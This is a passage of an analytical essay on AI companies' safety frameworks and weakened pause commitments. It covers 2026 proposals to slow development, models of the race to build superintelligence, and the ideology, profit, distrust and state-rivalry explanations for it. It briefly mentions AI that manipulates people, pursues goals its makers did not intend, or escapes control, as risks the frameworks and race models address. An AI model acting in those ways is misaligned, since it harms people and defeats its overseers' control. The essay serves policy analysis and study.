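Hassabis hopes for a golden era if everything goes well. His company Google DeepMind's framework now covers AI that manipulates people, AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and the risks of using powerful models inside the company, so it addresses loss of control more directly than the earlier rules did. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided an earlier commitment to pause. They could not tell from the published rules which part of Google, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

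Meta has also added provisions on loss of control. The reviewers praised its analysis of how harm might occur, but Meta keeps some thresholds secret. Although Zuckerberg argues against concentrating the power of superintelligence, Meta leaves decisions to release models to its management and gives its board no power over them.

Aims and rules contrast most sharply at xAI. Musk expects people to lose control of AI. His company publishes a framework with some useful thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure for responding when a model crosses one, nobody with defined authority to decide, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They described a gap between what Musk says and what his company does. Musk personally supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while xAI was mostly silent on policy.

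Alibaba had no published safety framework, even though Eddie Wu made superintelligence a company goal in 2025. The reviewers gave it some credit for its safety teams and for China's regulations, but one called relying entirely on the government for guidance "complete passivity".

The index does not cover Microsoft. Suleyman has promised to withhold superintelligence until Microsoft has proved it controllable, which is a stronger condition than the reviewers found in the other companies' frameworks. The promise is untested because Microsoft does not yet have a superintelligence.

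### Calls to slow down together

During 2026 the companies' leaders began asking for collective limits. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Hassabis had already said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all of them wanted other companies and countries, including China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. None of them offered to stop first, and they did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

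On 28 July, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate stop. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws requiring leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government would be able to block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

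The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement, and it would matter more as AI sped up development. If a company needed a year to build each new generation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 16 to 25 per cent to that time. If AI cut the time to three months, the same wait would add about 67 to 100 per cent. A fixed delay therefore has little effect on ordinary progress but limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. The phrase "much stronger" is a weakness, because a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

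David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulated industry has bent the rules to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The accusation has some force, because large companies can afford compliance departments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and rules written now might protect the companies already leading. Amodei also runs a company that would benefit from slower competitors.

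Parts of the plan weigh against Sacks's charge that such rules are a way to keep out start-ups. The waiting period would burden the developers that have the strongest models, including Anthropic, and the power to block training could be used against Anthropic itself. In its February policy, Anthropic also said that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Lawmakers would have to look at the thresholds to decide whether the charge is fair. It would fit rules that every developer must meet, but would be hard to sustain if the rules applied only to the few companies with the most powerful models.

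Supporting a proposal also commits a company to less than supporting a law does. Before the June declarations, OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and had reversed its position on an Illinois bill within a month. The index's reviewers called Google "largely uncooperative on policy" despite Hassabis's public concern. If OpenAI and Google lobby for a bill with the features Amodei described, their September support will be much more credible. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the pacing agenda had to apply to the whole industry.

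### Why the promises changed

The less charitable interpretation is that companies keep safety commitments until doing so would hurt their business. The revisions support this, because the companies have tended to add duties to report, which do them little harm, and remove duties to stop work, which could lose them their position in the market. If they had made these changes only because they had learned more, at least one of the four leading American developers might have decided it needed a stricter rule about pausing, but the reviewers found that all four had moved towards weaker ones. The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, as saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". He goes further than the documents do, since Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, although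 this does not oblige it to pause.

The companies say they revised their rules as they learned more, and that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. Anthropic did learn things after 2023, including how ambiguous its tests were. This explanation also predicts that companies would drop promises to stop and keep promises to report, because a single company's report is useful whatever its rivals do. Goodwill and how easy it is to report don't fully explain the growth in reporting, since laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks.

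Events in the last week of February 2026 support parts of both explanations. Days after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It lost the contract, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its AI. A company that always abandoned commitments that hurt its business would have given in. But OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the military.

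OpenAI also paused some of its work in September without waiting for an agreement. Its broken promise of computing power is the clearest evidence against the companies' explanation, because OpenAI could have kept it without its rivals' cooperation or better science. The retreat from pausing is more ambiguous. Competition gives companies a real reason to make a pause conditional, but if every company waits for the others, none of them will pause. Conditional promises can work only if someone all the companies trust checks whether each has met the conditions. The proposals of 2026 would require governments to arrange those checks.

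| Company | Stated aim | Commitment | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity, then superintelligence for everyone | Stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI (2018) | Altman left it out of "Our principles" (April 2026), but the charter stayed online |
| OpenAI | The same | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 for controlling superintelligence | Sources told Kahn the team never got close to it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
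| Anthropic | A "hugely better world" with most diseases defeated | Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities (2023) | Made conditional on competitors in February 2026; threshold for accelerated progress met in November |
| Google DeepMind | Scientific discovery and "radical abundance" | Pause under earlier versions of its framework | Effectively voided, according to the index's reviewers, though the framework now covers misalignment |
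| Meta | A personal superintelligence for everyone | Pause if a model approaches certain dangers | Weakened, though Meta added provisions on loss of control |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | Risk thresholds in its framework | No procedure linked them to decisions as of June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence that stays subordinate to people | Withhold it until Microsoft has proved that people can control it (2025) | Untested |
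| Alibaba | Superintelligence that improves itself | No published safety framework | Still none as of June 2026 |

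## Whether the aims drive the race to build superintelligence

When AI companies weakened their promises to pause, they mostly blamed the race between companies, and between states, to build the most advanced AI first. Some critics think the posthuman and cosmic aims started that race. Torres and Gebru argued in their 2024 paper that the race to AGI emerged out of the TESCREAL movement, and Torres repeats the argument in the encyclopedia article *TESCREAL*.

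The aims would drive the race only if they gave people a reason to build superintelligence quickly and a reason to build it before anyone else. For example, someone who longs to upload their mind may want superintelligence next year without caring which company builds it.

### The cost of delaying a vast future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for hurry. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is then

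10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second. Some readers may doubt that a simulation can be a person. Counting only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom then argues that a utilitarian who accepts these numbers should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years. A ten-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by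 more than one part in 100 million.

An executive who cares about the enormous number of people who might live in space therefore has a very strong reason to be careful and hardly any reason to rush, unless waiting is itself dangerous. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation before superintelligence arrived to prevent it. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the danger of waiting against the danger from AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

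Suppose that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation, and that superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, the delay would be worthwhile if a year of safety work removed more than about a hundredth of the risk. The exception matters mainly to people who think AI is already quite safe or that more time would barely make it safer.

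### Counting only the people alive now

Many people doubt that anyone has a duty to bring future people into existence. On a person-affecting view, the people who matter are mainly those who already exist, and many of them would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, each year of delay would lose roughly 0.7 per cent of the 8.3 billion people now alive.

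Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence today kills everyone, and q the chance if people wait a year. Launching today saves a share 1 − p of the people now alive, on average. Waiting saves 0.993 × (1 − q), because 0.7 per cent of them die first. Waiting is better when

p − q > 0.007 × (1 − q)

so a year's delay pays if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The bar is lower when the remaining risk is high, because many of the people who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If q is 50 per cent, a cut of 0.35 points is enough.

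The length of delay that is justified therefore depends heavily on whom one counts. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth at least 10 million years of delay to someone who counts all future people, but less than a year and a half to someone who counts only the living. The second figure is too low because it assumes that superintelligence would save everyone from the day it launched, when doctors would need time to develop treatments and get them to patients. If superintelligence could prevent only half of the deaths in a given year, half as large a reduction in risk would justify delaying it by that year.

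Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the riches of space, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first. Settling the galaxy can wait, so the reason to hurry comes from personal aims, such as curing ageing or being uploaded, which would have to be achieved soon for a 70-year-old who wants to live for centuries.

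### Surgery, with a pause before the operation

Bostrom makes the person-affecting case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play stays healthy, whereas everyone now alive will die without a medical breakthrough.

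In his simplest model, people without superintelligence live another 40 years on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and live another 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

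This model has little in common with most people's ethics. In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability can also stand for the share of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. The model would then justify a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Readers objected that hardly anyone would agree to this. An average can justify a risk that everyone shares equally, but it is a poor guide when some people die so that others can live longer.

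The more useful models ask how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work shrinks the risk by a constant proportion each year, and derives the best delay:

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The death rates before and after superintelligence are m₀ (1 in 40) and m₁ (1 in 1,400). The formula gives these delays if the risk starts at 50 per cent:

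| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | About 9 years |
| 50% | About 4 years |
| 90% | Under 2 years |

A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

That recommendation depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that people die at a constant 2.5 per cent a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years but is more than three times the real rate. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than he assumes. If the formula uses today's actual death rate, the best delay in the second row rises from about 9 years to about 20, and the first row changes from launching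 at once to waiting. The 20-year figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. Still, even on a person-affecting view, the case for haste is weaker than Bostrom's numbers make it look.

Bostrom tries several refinements. Caring less about distant years and being reluctant to gamble with one's life both favour a longer wait. A large improvement in the quality of life favours a shorter one. So does extra concern for the worst off, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time left. Healthy billionaires, who enjoy the present more than almost anybody, should therefore want to wait longer than most people. He allows that some may want AGI sooner for other reasons, such as glory, profit and influence.

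His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause before fully deploying it, usually for months or a few years. Researchers would learn most about safety during that pause because they could study the real system. He thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that the current lead is only "a small number of months". His argument for speed therefore counts partly against racing, since a close race would prevent the pause he considers most valuable.

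In a preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had put off analysing which choice would be best for all future generations, and that he might never get to it. He also told critics of the paper that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible ethics. The mathematician Olle Häggström was not reassured, and in *Full speed ahead* he described the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That label fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second.

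### The accelerationist reply

Effective accelerationists have two replies to the case for patience. The first is that delay causes deaths. The journalist Garrison Lovely discusses a claim of this kind by Marc Andreessen in *My cover story in Jacobin*, a summary of an article on AI and capitalism. This is the person-affecting argument without the part about risk. People do die while they wait for cures, but whether waiting causes more deaths than it prevents depends on how much risk it removes. Anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero will favour speed, because waiting could remove very little. Andreessen and his opponents therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, and a grander vision of the future would not settle that.

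The second reply is that nobody can stop AGI. An essay in The Guardian connects this claim with effective accelerationism and describes similar reasoning inside the laboratories, where people say that if they don't build it, somebody less responsible will. This is an odd reason to hurry, because if nobody can change when AGI arrives, pushing for speed is as pointless as pushing for delay. And if people can make it arrive sooner, they can also delay it, so they still have to decide how long to wait.

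The Guardian's version of the reasoning has a different problem: it concerns who builds AGI as well as when. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's calculations and still rush to build AGI because they feared what a competitor would do with it.

### Enmity and safety in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Chance decides each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

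A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind which team wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here covers anything that makes a rival's success worth less to a team than its own, including lost profit, lost glory and the fear that the rival will abuse its power, and it doesn't require hatred.

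Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, where µ is large if capability matters much more than risk-taking. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, because the rival who would otherwise have won was equally likely to succeed. But with n teams, it would have won 1 time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

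s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving the enmity makes both teams take every precaution. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, and enmity has to fall to 0.2 before it disappears.

When enmity is zero, the left side of the equation is zero, and cutting corners gains a team nothing. Multiplying every value by a trillion leaves the equation unchanged, so the size of the prize makes no difference by itself. A larger shared prize could even make the race safer. Suppose a leader values a flourishing galaxy at 1,000 whoever brings it about, and the glory of doing it at another 10. Enmity is then about 0.01, and the leader has little reason to take risks for the glory. If the leader expects only a modest improvement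 in human life, worth 10, the same glory raises enmity to 0.5.

Zero enmity also makes the race safe when every team knows how capable all the others are. The leading team's safety is then its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.1, it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions at full enmity, but all of them if enmity falls to 0.1. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams take the most precautions when they know least about one another. When teams know only their own capability, the formula leaves some risk from weak teams even as enmity nears zero, because the scores bunch together and a tiny cut in safety can win the race.

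In the model, the teams agree about how much risk each precaution removes, but real AI companies constantly disagree about this. A team that underestimates the danger could rush even without enmity toward its rivals. The model also has only one finishing line, whereas companies have released one generation of AI after another and could still fall behind.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two laboratories, A and B, are trying to build superintelligence, and A knows that B is careful. If A is careful too, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting there first, and the outcome has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. If A goes fast, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, but the chance of a safe outcome, whoever wins, falls to 85 per cent. A values its own safe success at 100, B's safe success at V, and a catastrophe at 0.

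Careful: 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × V) = 47.5 + 0.475V

Fast: 0.85 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × V) = 68 + 0.17V

| Value of the rival's success (V) | Expected value of care | Expected value of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 85 |
| 67 | About 79 | About 79 |
| 0 | 47.5 | 68 |

The laboratory should be careful if it would be just as happy for its rival to build the same utopia, and go fast if it sees no value in the rival's success. The switch from being careful to going fast comes when the rival's success is worth about 67 to the laboratory, or an enmity of roughly a third. Wanting the same utopia gives nobody a reason to race unless they also want to be the one who builds it.

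Distrust of a rival's competence can have the same effect even when both want the same future. Change the example so that the rival is reckless and its AI would be safe only 60 per cent of the time. A careful laboratory (safe 95 per cent of the time if it wins) would now win only 20 per cent of the time, and one that hurried (safe 85 per cent of the time if it wins) would win half the time. With V at 100, care gives

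0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67

and speed gives

0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 60 = 72.5

so hurrying is better, even though the laboratory would be delighted if the rival succeeded. The danger is that each laboratory may believe this about the other. Two careful teams that each think the other reckless will both hurry, and each will see the other's hurry as proof that it was right.

### Musk's reasons for entering the race

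Elon Musk is a useful test because he asked for a pause in AI training and founded an AI company in the same year. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports the explanation he gave in an online talk in July 2023. He said that AGI was going to happen, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. He also said that nobody should want one company to dominate AI.

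Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treat this as a collective action problem. Each leader joins the race because the others will carry on regardless, and joining makes the others more likely to carry on. In the race model, with full enmity and µ = 2, two teams take every precaution, but adding a third lowers everyone's safety to two-thirds and creates a 33 per cent chance of disaster. A well-meaning newcomer can still reduce the danger by being much safer than the other teams or by reducing the enmity between them. Musk's point about domination is fair, but the model leaves it out because it counts any superintelligence built without disaster as a success, even if the winner then rules the world.

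Musk addressed Cursor's staff by video in August 2026, on the day SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company, which makes AI coding tools. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported that he told them SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, notes that the report came from five anonymous insiders. He thinks SpaceX bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

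A fuller Chinese account of the same report, 董's *马斯克坦承Grok落后，收购Cursor只为追赶AI对手*, adds that Musk expected AI to become too advanced for people to control, and therefore thought SpaceX had to have it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control AI in the end, it shouldn't matter who builds it first.

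Musk could answer that parents lose control of their children too, but how they bring them up still matters. He has long said that he wants to give AI a love of truth before it outgrows its makers. This would be a reason to win only if he believed that his company would do this better than Anthropic or OpenAI. None of these accounts has him telling the staff so, and Landymore remarks that he didn't claim to be the only one who could be trusted. He praised Anthropic as the leader. The insiders' recollections were mostly about losing, which is close to enmity in the model's sense.

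The accounts also don't mention spreading consciousness to the stars. Insiders may have left it out because it was old news, and a call with a newly bought company is a natural time to talk about competitors. Still, Musk was trying to inspire more than a thousand people to work harder, and the reasons insiders gave reporters were that SpaceX was behind and had to be first.

### The case for ideology

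*The Compendium*, by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and three co-authors, who oppose the race to AGI, makes the clearest case that ideology drives it. It argues that the race was driven by ideologically motivated people, whom the big technology companies backed later. Karen Hao makes a related argument in an interview with Bellan (2025), *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, where she compares the AI industry to the European colonial powers. She argues that Christianity justified their expansion and that the promise of AGI for all humanity now does the same for the industry, with OpenAI as its chief evangelist.

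The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI supports the first half of the Compendium's account, because people whose main interest was money had easier ways to make it. Legg and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, when few investors thought AGI was a business, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

However, the second half is a concession that the race grew to its present size on money from companies that didn't share the founders' ideas. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on how to avoid superintelligence, argues that the people deliberately pursuing it have larger aims than the productivity their companies talk about in public. The essay calls these aims "seldom said out loud". Most company announcements do leave them out, but Altman's blog and SpaceX's prospectus state them.

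Many people who hold these aims oppose the race, which is evidence against the idea that the aims drive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky hopes for a posthuman future as much as anyone in the industry, yet Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which he co-founded, propose a treaty to restrict AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, restricts research and tracks AI chips, possibly for decades. *Astronomical Waste* suggests that somebody who values a vast future and thinks the risk is high would support this kind of delay.

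Altman's record also counts against a simple link between aims and speed. He wrote less about humans merging with machines after ChatGPT appeared, while his company was building much faster than before. If posthuman hopes were driving the pace, one would expect them to grow or at least hold steady as it increased. He may have kept the hopes and said less about them, but then something else must explain the acceleration.

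The evidence supports a more modest version of the ideological explanation much better. People had to believe that AGI was possible and would transform the world before they would spend ten years working on it, and in 2010 that belief was common mainly among transhumanists and their friends. But people could believe this without wanting a posthuman future. A founder who wanted only cheap medicine and government by humans would have had as much reason to start a laboratory if they believed AGI could be built.

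### The case for profit

Lovely takes successionism seriously enough to open his Jacobin article, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), with Larry Page and Richard Sutton saying that machines should succeed people, but he explains the race mainly in economic terms. In *My cover story in Jacobin* he writes that the quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms hides a more important one, between those who want AI to earn more money and those who want to make it "more human".

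He develops the argument in his book *Obsolete*. In an excerpt published with *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (Lovely, 2026), he says people should think of AGI as a machine that produces labour, not as a new kind of mind. Owners have always been able to replace some workers with machines, but they have still needed people, who take years to raise and educate. A machine that can do any job would remove that limit. He notes that OpenAI defines AGI by its ability to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and describes the project as an attempt to turn capital into other people's unemployment for the benefit of shareholders.

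The argument explains why so much money is available and why a company would want to build AGI first, since whoever could sell labour cheaply would take business from nearly everyone. But Lovely also writes that the leading figures have defined themselves by their faith in machine intelligence. So in his account greed isn't the only motive, and the race also depends on believers, at least to persuade investors that AGI can be built.

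Some of the best evidence that profit drives the race is the definition of AGI that Microsoft and OpenAI used in their partnership, which AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* discusses. They defined AGI as a system able to earn $100 billion in profits, which shows what Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was paying for. The definition doesn't show that OpenAI wants only money, because lawyers needed a figure that a court could check, and nobody can measure whether a machine has become a worthy successor.

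Musk's reported measure of success in AI is also financial. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, an article on an investment site, says that Musk uses revenue per GPU (the type of chip that trains and runs AI models). Ehsan argues that, by this measure, SpaceX might do best by helping its rivals win. That would be a strange strategy for a company that mainly wanted to build superintelligence itself rather than earn revenue.

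Meta is the clearest case of a company racing to build superintelligence without talking about a posthuman future. Zuckerberg describes a future of personal tutors and small businesses, yet The Economist's *Artificially incautious* (2025) reported that he was offering researchers nine-figure salaries and building a data centre the size of Manhattan, which would use as much energy in a year as New Zealand. At the time, Altman was planning to spend $500 billion in America alone. The two men said very different things about humanity's destiny, but neither was obviously more eager to build.

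Profit explains the beginning of the race less well. OpenAI's founders accepted limits on investors' returns that no ordinary business would accept, although they later removed them. Profit also doesn't explain why the leaders are so anxious about particular competitors, since an investor who wanted a share of the profits from AGI could buy stock in several companies and not care which one won.

### The case for distrust

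The history of how the labs were founded closely fits the view that distrust drives the race. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they feared Google, as the founders' emails confirm. Researchers who had lost confidence in OpenAI then left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each new lab promised to be a safer or more trustworthy alternative, but also added a competitor.

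In the race model's terms, these people had similar hopes and high enmity. Musk and Page both expected intelligence to spread through the galaxy in largely digital form, and Altman and Musk had both written about merging with machines. Sharing these aims was not enough to make them cooperate. OpenAI promised in its charter to help a safety-conscious rival, which would have brought its enmity close to zero had it acted on the promise.

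Distrust and ambition are hard to separate. Someone who says "I must build it because they can't be trusted" may sincerely fear a competitor, or may want the power and find the fear convenient. Sutskever and Brockman suspected Musk of the second motive in 2017. One way to distinguish the two is by what a leader would accept. Someone who only feared a rival should be content with an arrangement that kept AGI out of anyone's sole control, including their own. The 2026 calls for companies to slow down together are consistent with fear, but an ambitious leader could make the same offer without expecting anyone to accept it.

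### The case for rivalry between states

The fourth explanation is that companies race because America and China do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning from four assumptions:

1. It is possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. A country's security therefore depends on who gets it first.
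4. Some other country is racing or will race.

They represent the resulting choice as a prisoner's dilemma, with numbers that show only which outcomes a state prefers:

| Own choice | If the other state holds back | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

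Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers are wrong. Racing increases the chance that an AI escapes control, that someone misuses it, or that a frightened rival starts a war to stop the other side from winning. The winner would suffer from these too, and might not gain the power to dominate everyone else. If racing alone is worth less than 3, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back as well. Neither side then has to act against its own interest, but each needs assurance that the other will hold back, which verification can help provide.

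The rivalry with China has influenced American policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. Amodei and Altman have both said that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. American companies would also risk losing their lead to Chinese competitors if they stopped. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

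But the race between companies began before the commission's report. DeepMind and OpenAI were founded years earlier, and OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, another California company. Appeals to rivalry between states also serve other motives. OpenAI argued that certain rules, such as those on its use of copyrighted material, would harm America's prospects against China, but those rules would also have harmed OpenAI. AI Now makes a similar point about talk of AGI in general, which it thinks gives the race a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

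### Predictions and outcomes

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Believers start laboratories before they can make money, and people without posthuman aims stay out | Believers did come first, but Meta joined without such aims, and some believers want a ban |
| Profit | Companies of every outlook join once AI looks lucrative, and spending follows expected revenue | Spending soared after ChatGPT, but several founders began long before a profit was in sight |
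| Distrust | People found new laboratories because they fear the existing ones, even when their aims are similar | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began this way |
| State rivalry | Governments push companies to hurry, and companies mainly fear foreign competitors | Washington adopted the goal of winning, but the companies were already racing one another at home |

None of the four predictions fails completely, partly because the causes mattered at different times. Belief in superintelligence mattered most when hardly anyone but believers would fund the work. Distrust then turned one laboratory into several, and investors gave them the money to compete on an enormous scale. The race was already sustaining itself by the time governments took a serious interest.

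The explanations also imply different ways to slow the race. If ideology were the main cause, critics could help slow it by persuading a few dozen people to want something else. But if Altman and Musk gave up their posthuman hopes, Meta would still be building its data centres, investors would still expect a return, and each company would still fear its rivals. Those pressures would ease only if AI became less profitable, or if companies and governments could check that their rivals had slowed down.
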